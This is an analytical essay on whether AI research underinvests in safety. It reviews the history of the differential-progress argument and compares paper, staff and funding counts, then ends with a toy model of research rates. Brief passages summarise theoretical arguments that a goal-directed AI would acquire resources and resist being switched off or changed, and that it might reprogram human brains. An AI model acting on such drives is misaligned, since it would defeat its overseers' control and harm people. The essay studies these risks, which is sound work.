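# Too little safety research and too much AGI research: the argument, the evidence and the case for global coordination

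## The argument and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Companies, universities and governments spend heavily on research that might produce it, and much less on research into keeping such a system from doing harm. Some writers on AI risk conclude from this imbalance that encouraging AI research in general makes a catastrophe more likely. A further argument is that if the danger lies in building AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe, somebody has to hold back, but no company or country can safely do so alone. The world would therefore have to coordinate or limit AGI development together.

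### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) apply the term to systems that perform at or above the human level in many domains, including ones new to them. They contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which does well only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. They draw a sharp line between the two for simplicity and do not claim that the real difference is so clear. An AGI does not have to think like a person. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain.

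Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to keep them from causing serious harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy set a demanding standard for safe AGI, which is that it should respect human values. They mean the basic values that nearly everyone shares, such as not wanting machines to destroy humanity or forcibly reprogram people's brains. A project can be both capabilities and safety research. For example, a method that gets a system to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also a better product.

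The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which reserves the term for outcomes that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Humanity could therefore survive an existential disaster but never recover from it. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but not existential, since people could eventually rebuild. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the word more narrowly, for threats of human extinction, and call a risk catastrophic if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. Under their definitions, an AGI accident that killed fifty million people and then ended would be catastrophic but not existential.

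### Six premises

Written out, the case has six premises.

1. Safety research is a small part of AI research.
2. General encouragement brings AGI nearer faster than it brings the means of making AGI safe.
3. The more teams compete to build AGI, the less care they take.
4. Safety research can advance without advancing capabilities equally.
5. Redirecting research towards safety, or slowing capabilities research, is worth its cost.
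6. Restraint works only if developers and governments coordinate it.

General encouragement here means adding money, people or prestige to the field without steering them, for example through a tax credit for AI companies or scholarships for machine learning students. Without steering, new researchers will probably divide between safety and other work much as existing researchers have. If one AI researcher in fifty works on safety (an illustrative figure, since the real one depends on who is counting and how), a scheme that brings in a thousand new researchers would add 20 to safety and 980 to everything else.

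That arithmetic does not show that the scheme does harm, because a small share for safety might be enough if the problem were easy. The argument therefore also depends on a claim about speed. Competition is a separate worry. Even if researchers had already worked out how to build AGI safely, a team afraid of losing a race might skip the expensive steps. Together, the small share, the difference in speed and the loss of care lead to the conclusion that broad encouragement is dangerous. Someone can accept this conclusion and still think AGI well worth having, and still favour spending much more on AI research, provided the money goes to safety.

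The remaining premises concern what to do. If safety research cannot get ahead of capabilities research (the AGI researcher Pei Wang has objected along these lines), then moving money into safety achieves little, and slowing down is the only remedy left. If slowing or redirecting research would sacrifice too many benefits, the right response to a real danger may be to accept it. The claim about coordination can also be used to argue against restraint, since a person who believes that restraint works only when everyone joins in, and that this will never happen, has a reason to oppose it altogether.

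### Why unsafe AGI is easier to reach

The claim about speed rests on the fact that developers need to know how to build AGI and how to make it safe to build a safe AGI, but only how to build it to produce an unsafe one. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for discussion of AI safety research, makes this argument about "Friendly AI", an older name for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Friendly AI requires both AGI and a theory of friendliness, whereas work on AGI alone might produce unfriendly AI. Progress towards AGI therefore increases risk, at least when nobody combines it with work on safety.

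Let A be the date when someone can first build AGI, and S the date when researchers know how to make it safe. Unsafe AGI becomes possible at A, and safe AGI becomes possible at the later of the two dates. If A comes first, developers can build only unsafe AGI for a period of S − A, and if S comes first, there is no such period.

Say that A lies twenty years away and S thirty, so that the dangerous period lasts ten years. Now a wave of funding arrives, most of it for capabilities, and takes eight years off A and three off S. AGI is twelve years away, the knowledge of how to make it safe is twenty-seven, and the dangerous period has grown to fifteen. Safety research went faster than it would have done without the money, and the world is worse off anyway. Had the funding taken five years off both dates, the period would have stayed at ten years and merely begun sooner. (The numbers are invented.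 The point is only that the comparison matters, and that "safety research also benefits" is no answer by itself.)

The asymmetry alone does not prove that general encouragement is harmful. It is harmful only if safety would arrive later than AGI and encouragement widens the gap. If researchers learned most of what they need to know about safety by building more capable systems, work on capabilities would bring S forward too, perhaps by as much as it brings A forward. And if sufficiently intelligent machines turned out to behave well by default, there would be no separate safety work to wait for.

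Sotala and Yampolskiy collect the reasons for doubting that intelligence alone would make a machine behave well. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a machine can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, including goals that people would find worthless. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have both argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off or changed, since both help it achieve that goal. Writing down better goals is also hard. For example, a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they want things that are easy to supply. These are theoretical arguments about how a goal-directed agent would behave, and their force depends on how closely real AGI systems resemble such an agent.

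Sotala and Yampolskiy add a condition that makes the asymmetry worse. To avoid catastrophe, somebody must ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe, or stop the unsafe ones from doing much damage. A careful laboratory that finishes first has not removed the danger if a careless one finishes a year later and nothing stops its AGI from doing harm. In the notation above, the dangerous period lasts beyond S, until developers use what researchers know.

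### How the argument developed

The fear of runaway machine intelligence is much older than the argument about research priorities. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be clever enough to improve their own intelligence, and would then find further improvements and quickly surpass humans. Good called this an intelligence explosion. It could leave little time to correct a mistake, which raises the stakes of building AGI before the safety research is done.

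The idea of choosing the order in which technologies are developed comes from Bostrom, who thought that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not for microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could destroy humanity. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

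In 2002, Bostrom applied this principle to AI differently from later writers. He placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth on a list of sudden extinction scenarios, ranked roughly by likelihood. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But he also counted superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, and called getting it early desirable. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with other threats, for example by shortening the time between the first dangerous nanotechnology and a working defence against it. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

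So differential development does not, by itself, imply that AI should be slowed down. Under Bostrom's 2002 assumptions, it implied nearly the opposite. The warning against general encouragement follows only if the risk from superintelligence depends heavily on how much safety work comes first, and if a later arrival leaves time for more of that work. If the risk were the same whenever superintelligence arrived, Bostrom's case for reaching it sooner would be a good one.

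Bostrom had already made other parts of the argument, though he was writing about existential risks of every kind. He complained that scholars had produced more work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He also explained why national action falls short, using nanotechnology as his example. Most countries could outlaw a destructive version of it and still gain little safety if less scrupulous countries went ahead. He held that in an extreme case a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refused to accept controls.

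Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked about the order of discoveries within AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it, as does his 2012 chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he pointed out in the 2008 chapter that safety research might show whole classes of AGI design to be fundamentally unsafe. They agree, and add that people had better find this out before they have invested heavily in those designs. This is a reason to start safety research early even if AGI is not close, because money, careers and software gather around whichever approach works first and make it hard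 to abandon.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, gave the idea its usual name, differential intellectual progress, which they define as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means that work on the philosophical, scientific and technological problems of safety should outpace work on capability, so that people develop safe superhuman AIs before they develop arbitrary ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon examine three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow; and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. They recommend ways to make a controlled explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one.

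Muehlhauser and Salamon regard Bostrom's differential technological development as a special case of their own idea, according to *Differential intellectual progress*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. Bostrom wrote about developing and deploying technologies, while they wrote about knowledge, including philosophy. A plan built on knowledge can begin long before there is any AGI to regulate. Their definition also sets a target for relative speed, so doubling the safety budget while tripling the capabilities budget would be hard to defend as differential progress, even though safety researchers would have more money than ever.

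Before the chapter was in print, a reader raised an objection in the comments under Muehlhauser's post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*. The reader suggested that market forces might do much to make machines safe, since people (except possibly the military) will not buy unsafe ones. The reader also argued that a group that gives up certain technologies on its own may only weaken itself and let others take the lead, which could easily do more harm than good. Giving them up globally would avoid this, the reader said, but would require solving a considerable coordination problem, which the world might not do until shortly before advanced machine intelligence arrives. The point about markets looks weak to me when the harm falls on people other than the buyers and sellers, since buyers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The point about acting alone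 is much stronger, and the case for global coordination is in effect a response to it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy brought these strands together in their survey and acknowledged the main practical difficulty: nobody knows for certain which kinds of progress to speed up and which to slow down. Better communication networks could make AGI more dangerous, because a hostile system could reach more machines, but they could also make the world's networks harder to attack. The same doubt applies to AGI research itself. Yudkowsky's side of the dispute holds that building AGI is dangerous while the philosophical problems of safety remain unsolved. The AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argue for investing in AGI early, on the grounds that progress will be slow and gradual while tools and hardware are still primitive.

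The survey also contains the argument about competition in nearly its present form. Sotala and Yampolskiy credit the economist James Miller with the argument that the more developers there are, the more risks all of them are likely to take, because each reasons that somebody else might take a given risk first. They conclude that regulation has to be global, since even one nation's refusal might lead to catastrophe, and concede that limits in some countries could give others an incentive to go faster. They still favour regulation, because an AGI arms race seems to them one of the worst possible scenarios and because many technologies have come under international rules before, but they do not claim to know which form would work best.

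All six premises presuppose that AGI could be catastrophic, which some researchers reject. Others accept that it might be dangerous but think the danger is too remote to act on. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, a person who wants to ignore the risk completely needs to be confident that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that very little useful work is possible yet, or that it would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. They thought none of these claims deserved such confidence. This is a fairly modest argument for paying attention to the risk. Slowing a whole field of research, or asking rival governments to limit it together, requires a much stronger argument than that the danger can't be ruled out.

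## How much AI research is about safety

The claim that safety research is a small part of AI research looks like the easiest of the six premises to check, because it can be tested by counting papers. Several counts for recent years range from 16% of papers down to a fraction of one per cent. Some of that spread reflects growth in safety research, but most of it comes from disagreement over what counts as safety research and what to compare it with.

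### What to count

A small sticker on a stop sign can make an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. Research on preventing such errors makes self-driving cars safer, but it is much less clear whether it helps keep an AGI from causing a catastrophe.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, call AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and count papers in three technical areas: robustness (keeping systems from failing in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want instead of being given a goal in advance). They started from a map that groups scientific papers by who cites whom and used keywords to find 42 candidate groups. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight groups, which held 15,197 papers. One group of 4,406 papers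 dealt almost entirely with inputs designed to fool a system, such as an altered stop sign. Toner and Acharya warn that their groups include some papers they would not call safety research and miss others that they would.

The share of AI research that counts as safety also depends on whether safety includes fairness, discrimination and other present-day harms, usually called AI ethics, which is disputed. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, though without the 2025 papers from two of the largest. They filtered the papers with hand-made keyword lists and then with a language model, which left three groups: 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. Purely safety papers therefore make up 2.8% of the total, and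 all three groups together make up 6.3%. They also found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, either safety or ethics.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to define AI safety around catastrophe. Silva (2026) argues in *Whose Safety?* that, under such a definition, harm to some people counts as a safety problem while harm to others counts as mere bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted, eight mention race and none names Black communities.

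That is a serious criticism of how the field and its funders set priorities, but the narrower definition is the right one for testing the first premise. The premise is about research that might keep AGI from causing a disaster. An audit of racial bias in a hospital's software may be valuable, but it is mostly not that kind of research, and counting it would overstate the safety share.

### The main conferences

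Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at three annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers these conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety (work on frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

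It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. In 2019 the conferences accepted nine safety papers out of 2,701, or 0.3%. The share was still only 1.0% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023, then rose to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 out of 11,979). The 2026 share describes the present better than the 4.2% average for the whole period.

The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML. A full-year figure has to wait for NeurIPS, whose workshops will be held between 11 and 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops*). Including NeurIPS would probably change the percentage little, because the three conferences have had similar safety shares.

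Silva's count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences provides a check. The conferences include the same three, along with others on language processing and on ethics. Silva's definition of safety is close to the one in the LessWrong post: aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Reliability and ethics again have their own classes. The safety share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* The agreement is reassuring, but the two counts aren't fully independent. They share thousands of papers, and both use a language model to classify each paper from its title and abstract, so both could wrongly include a paper that mentions safety mainly because the subject is fashionable.

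Broader definitions give larger shares and much slower growth. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords on topics including hate speech, discrimination, misinformation and factual errors. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) uses another broad category, "responsible AI", in its annual survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The survey reports 1,278 such papers at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 in 2023.

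Put beside the narrow counts, these figures say something about where the growth happened. In 2022 the keyword count gave a share about nine times as large as the LessWrong classification did. By 2025 it was only about twice as large. Research on the harms of ordinary AI products was already common before chatbots took off, and what has multiplied since is work on the behaviour of highly capable models. (Some of that may be relabelling. A robustness researcher who tested image classifiers in 2020 and tests chatbots now may have moved from one class to another without changing method very much.)

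The safety papers are also concentrated in four subjects, which account for almost three-quarters of the total over all eight years. Of these papers, 657 are about interpretability, 457 are about alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend), 298 are about robustness to attack, and 286 are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people can't easily check, has 164 papers.

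Some of the subjects closest to the fear of an uncontrollable AGI barely appear. The classification includes 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 53 on monitoring, 34 on scheming and deception, 27 on the theory of goal-directed agents, nine on control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to) and five on "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). That is 183 papers in eight years, or about one in every 305 accepted.

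The safety papers outside the 183 also matter. Interpretability, for example, might turn out to be the best way to catch a scheming model. Conferences also give a poor view of the newer subjects because, as the post acknowledges, much safety work appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. The post's totals therefore show how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, not how much safety research exists. The post also doesn't score papers for relevance to existential risk. It reports that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes disagree.

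The share of safety papers linked to specialist safety organisations, training programmes or funders has fallen. A second search, using a list of these groups, found links for about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text was available. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The method misses some links, including about a tenth of affiliations by the post's own estimate, but too few to explain a fall this large. The specialist organisations publish more every year, but output from people outside them has grown far faster.

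The field's recent growth has leaned towards safety more than its existing work did, which matters for the argument about general encouragement. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers at the three conferences increased by 3,344 and the number of safety papers increased by 374. Safety therefore made up about 11% of the increase, when its average share was 4% to 6%. These figures don't show how much of the shift happened without steering. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of only 120 of the 2,328 safety papers.

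Safety's share of papers has grown, but so has the gap in absolute numbers. The conferences accepted 2,683 more papers on other subjects than on safety in 2019, and 10,761 more in 2025. The growth in share is encouraging if safety research needs to keep a certain proportion to the rest, but the widening gap matters more if every advance in capabilities creates its own safety problem.

### All AI articles

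Writers on AI risk most readily quote the estimate that 2% of AI research is about safety. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University that searches a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research, and found that safety research had grown 315% over the period. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole had also grown.

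ETO's online almanac, which now runs to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024. It gives this as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research in the same years, which implies about two million AI articles in total. Safety's share is therefore a little under 3%. ETO does not state that percentage in either source, and both inputs are rounded, so it is safer to say "between 2% and 3%" than to claim that the share has risen by half.

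This is notable because ETO defines AI safety very broadly. It counts any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, including work on explainability, unwanted bias, the implementation of fairness and the testing of deployed systems, as well as alignment and control. It mostly leaves out public policy, privacy-preserving methods and philosophical work on what fairness is. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO then built a classifier that imperfectly applies their judgement to the rest. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that people in the field have both praised and criticised the broadening of "AI safety" to cover matters such as bias.

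A broad definition of safety research gives a share of 2% or 3%, while the narrow definitions used for the conferences give 6% to 8%. The broad definition gives a lower share because it is applied to a much wider range of papers. ETO's two million articles include applied work, such as training models to read hospital scans or using machine learning for scheduling. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish new AI methods, and the researchers who develop those methods are the most likely to worry about where they lead.

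Research on medical scans may not belong in the comparison, since a better tumour detector does little to bring AGI nearer. Leaving such work out makes the imbalance look smaller. ETO counts 56,000 safety articles and more than 130,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 on large language models, the kind of system that currently most resembles a route to AGI. But this comparison overstates the relative amount of safety research, because many of the safety articles are about image classifiers or lending software and have nothing to do with language models, while others are counted in both groups.

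### Company research, published and unpublished

The share of research devoted to safety matters most at the companies building the most capable systems, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring it. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so it credits each institution in proportion to its share of the authors. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

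These are the highest shares in any of the counts, partly because the denominator contains only generative AI research and the numerator includes work on bias, reliability and policy. Strauss and colleagues' own worry is that the companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release and neglect what happens afterwards. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion.

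In January, Finke (2026) did a simpler count for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, using the publications that three companies list on their own websites. The count covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model classified each item as safety or not from its title, and Finke fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly. Anthropic's was clearly falling, which surprised Finke, given the company's reputation.

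Readers soon found reasons to doubt the comparison between companies. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate website that the program did not cover. DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots and is free to publish it, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. Finke had already conceded that a blog post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers.

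One commenter argued that the important question is what fraction of a laboratory's work on frontier language models concerns safety, and that Finke's sources cannot show this because laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. They are more willing to publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful. The objection applies well beyond this count. Finke replied that successful results would surely appear after six months or so, and the commenter answered that they mostly do not appear.

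If the commenter is right, published papers make a laboratory look more devoted to safety than it is. For example, if a laboratory completed 100 safety projects and 2,000 capabilities projects in a year, and published 80 of the safety projects and 400 of the capabilities projects, safety would make up 17% of its publications but only about 5% of its work. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. Secrecy can also make a laboratory look less devoted to safety than it is. According to Finke, safety researchers at DeepMind say it is getting harder to get permission to publish, and a company may have security reasons not to disclose a weakness it has found.

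The evidence that companies are withholding more is fairly good. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models and that the most capable systems are the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. ETO's figures have the same gap on a larger scale. They leave out hidden military and commercial research, and ETO says it has no way of knowing how much of it there is or how including it would change the figures.

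Secrecy can explain at most part of the rise in the safety share at the conferences. If companies had stopped submitting capabilities papers, the share would have risen without anyone doing more safety research. But the number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, and the conferences also accepted more papers on other subjects in 2025 than in 2023. Because of secrecy, the 8.3% covers only open research, and the split inside the companies most likely to build AGI could be a good deal worse.

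### People

Head counts ought to avoid the problem of unpublished work. The best-known list, from September 2025, covers 70 organisations doing technical safety research and 45 doing governance, policy and advocacy. It puts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in the rest, so 1,100 altogether, against about 300 and 100 in 2022. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.)

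Critics pointed out that this figure counts people at organisations known for AI safety. It leaves out university researchers who work only on AI safety but never use the label, and one commenter suggested looking for more at Chinese institutes. The figure also overcounts in places. A member of one Cambridge centre, listed as having 25 people, said that perhaps a quarter of them worked on matters relevant to advanced AI. The compiler, who had built the list from web searches and organisations' websites, accepted the main criticism.

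Roytburg and Miller's data give an idea of how many people the list leaves out. They identified 9,634 authors whose conference papers on safety or ethics had only safety keywords. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more such papers. The rest, who wrote one each, are mostly not safety specialists, and many may be students or collaborators who will never write another. Still, they did some of the work, and a count of full-time staff at specialist organisations excludes them.

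*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff. That is roughly 3.4%.

The figure deserves some suspicion, partly because it is second-hand. The 11,000 also presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the safety share of research staff must be higher. The share also depends on who counts as safety staff. Mentat's summary gives OpenAI about 200, while the list from six months earlier gives it 15 for technical research and 10 for governance. OpenAI can't plausibly have grown its safety staff eightfold in half a year. More likely, the larger count includes people who build content filters, run evaluations and handle abuse, while the smaller one includes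 only people who research alignment and similar problems full-time.

The list implies that technical safety staff have grown by about 21% a year. One reader estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30% to 40% a year, based partly on the yearly output of machine learning papers having doubled about every two years. If both estimates are right, dedicated safety researchers are becoming a smaller part of the field even as safety papers become a larger part of its output. This is possible because most of the new safety papers come from people outside the specialist organisations, according to data on authors' affiliations.

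### Money

The ratio of AI safety research to other AI research is most lopsided when measured by funding. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, made about $400 million in publicly listed safety grants in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025, and nobody else on a 2026 list of eleven funders gave more than $35 million. The total for 2025 is roughly $550 million, including some money counted twice because one funder gave it through another.

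Estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, which would be triple the 2025 total. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of that after giving nothing in 2025. Its programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models, so not all of the $250 million will pay for safety research in the first premise's sense.

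The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. That is over 500 times what the eleven funders gave that year, and more than 700 times the grants from Coefficient Giving. The figure mostly excludes large technology companies' capital spending on their own data centres and chips, which would increase both ratios.

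Ratios like these, which people use to shock audiences, are weak evidence for the first premise. Grants pay for salaries, university projects, training programmes and some political advocacy. Investment and capital spending pay mostly for buildings, electricity and chips, and data centres are used much of the time to answer customers' questions, which is not research. Investors also expect their money back with a profit, whereas foundations do not.

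The two sums also overlap. Anthropic's interpretability team and OpenAI's safety staff are funded from the companies' own budgets, including their computing, so part of the $285.9 billion is safety spending. Neither sum includes public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 50 technical staff according to the staff list. A fair comparison would be between each company's spending on safety research and its spending on capabilities research, with computing included in both, but outsiders have very little information about either. The ratio would surely be far less extreme than one in 500. It might still be lower than one in twelve, because training a more capable model uses enormous amounts of computing and many safety experiments do not.

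### The counts together

The table runs from the largest share to the smallest. Where a source gives no percentage, the figure is simple division.

| Count | Period | Safety | Compared with | Share | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues, companies | 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability papers | Generative AI papers from five companies | 16% | 1 in 6 |
| Strauss and colleagues, universities | 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability papers | Generative AI papers from six universities | 12% | 1 in 8 |
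| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2025 | Over 2,000 papers, broad keywords | Papers at leading AI conferences | 12% | 1 in 8 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 papers | 11,979 papers | 8.3% | 1 in 12 |
| Silva | 2025 | Papers on highly capable systems | 20,160 papers at ten conferences | 6.4% | 1 in 16 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 papers | 55,794 papers | 4.2% | 1 in 24 |
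| Olson, as reported by Mentat | 2026 | 373 staff | Over 11,000 staff at four companies | 3.4% | 1 in 30 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020 to 2025 | 2,874 papers, safety keywords only | 102,329 papers at twelve conferences | 2.8% | 1 in 36 |
| ETO, newer almanac | 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 articles, broad definition | About 2 million AI articles | Under 3% | 1 in 36 |
| ETO, older figure | 2017 to 2022 | About 30,000 articles, broad definition | All AI articles | 2% | 1 in 50 |
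| Scheming, control and four related subjects | 2019 to 2026 | 183 papers | 55,794 papers | 0.3% | 1 in 305 |
| Philanthropic grants | 2025 | About $550 million | $285.9 billion of US private investment | 0.2% | 1 in 500 |
| Staff of safety organisations | 2025 | About 1,100 full-time equivalents | No matching total | n/a | n/a |

One new paper in twelve at the leading conferences is about safety, but safety gets one dollar in 500. Both figures are real, and the problem can look manageable or dire depending on which one a writer cites. The counts of papers, staff and dollars use different definitions of safety and different comparison groups, and these differences account for most of the apparent drop in safety's share from one measure to the next.

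Paper counts are the best evidence about open research because they come with written definitions, and the LessWrong post's data are also public. They show that one common version of the first premise, that mainstream machine learning publishes almost nothing on the safety of advanced AI, is out of date. That claim was fair in 2019 and not badly wrong in 2022, but about a thousand such papers now appear each year. The 2% figure also needs care, because it covers all AI research, including work in hospitals, and is based on a much broader definition of safety than most people quoting it have in mind.

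The weaker version, that safety is a small minority of AI research, holds on every count in the table, including the ones most generous to safety. A stronger version also holds for particular subjects: conference papers on controlling a hostile system, or on detecting one that schemes, remain very rare. Whether the same imbalance exists inside the leading companies is the part that matters most, and there the published record is least reliable, probably erring on the flattering side. (Whether papers that count as safety research also make systems more capable is a separate difficulty, which no count of titles can settle.)

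None of this shows that 8% is too little, since an easy problem might need no more. But the newer figures change how much safety research would come from encouraging AI research in general. If a scheme brought the conferences a thousand extra papers, about three would have been on safety at the 2019 share, compared with 83 at the 2026 share, when the other 917 would be on other topics.

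## How the amount of research affects whether safety comes first

The second premise is that general encouragement speeds up AGI more than it speeds up the means of making AGI safe. Whether this is true depends on how much work each still needs, how quickly researchers get through it, and how much extra researchers would help. A simple model separates these factors. Its numbers are made up for illustration and are not a forecast.

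### Two amounts of work and two rates

Suppose building AGI needs C more units of work and researchers do c units a year, while making AGI safe needs S more units and researchers do s units a year. AGI becomes possible after C/c years, and researchers know how to make it safe after S/s years. Safety comes first if S/s is smaller than C/c, which is the same as s/c being larger than S/C. In other words, the ratio of safety work to capabilities work done each year must be larger than the ratio of safety work to capabilities work still needed.

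If the world does one unit of safety work for every twelve units of capabilities work, safety comes first when it needs a twentieth as much work as AGI, but far too late when it needs half as much. Counts of papers and staff give a rough idea of the ratio of safety to capabilities work being done (s/c), but nobody has a good estimate of the ratio of work needed (S/C).

Now let encouragement double both rates. The times become C/2c and S/2s, and whichever job was going to finish first still does. If AGI was 20 years away and safety 30, they are now 10 and 15 years away. The dangerous period has halved from ten years to five. So multiplying all research equally does not make matters worse in this model, at least if the length of that period is what counts. (Five years at double the pace contain as much research as ten years did before, so a person who worries about how much developers will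 do in the meantime has gained nothing.)

The share of researchers who work on safety can change whether safety or AGI comes first. New researchers raise that share only if a larger proportion of them work on safety than in the current field. Suppose a field has 60 people in safety and 940 in capabilities, with 1,800 person-years of safety work and 18,800 of capabilities work remaining. At that staffing, AGI is 20 years away and safety is 30. Now suppose 500 more people join.

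| Newcomers who work on safety | AGI arrives after | Safety arrives after | Dangerous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2%) | 13.1 years | 25.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 30 (6%, the present average) | 13.3 years | 20.0 years | 6.7 years |
| 60 (12%) | 13.6 years | 15.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 (20%) | 14.0 years | 11.3 years | None |

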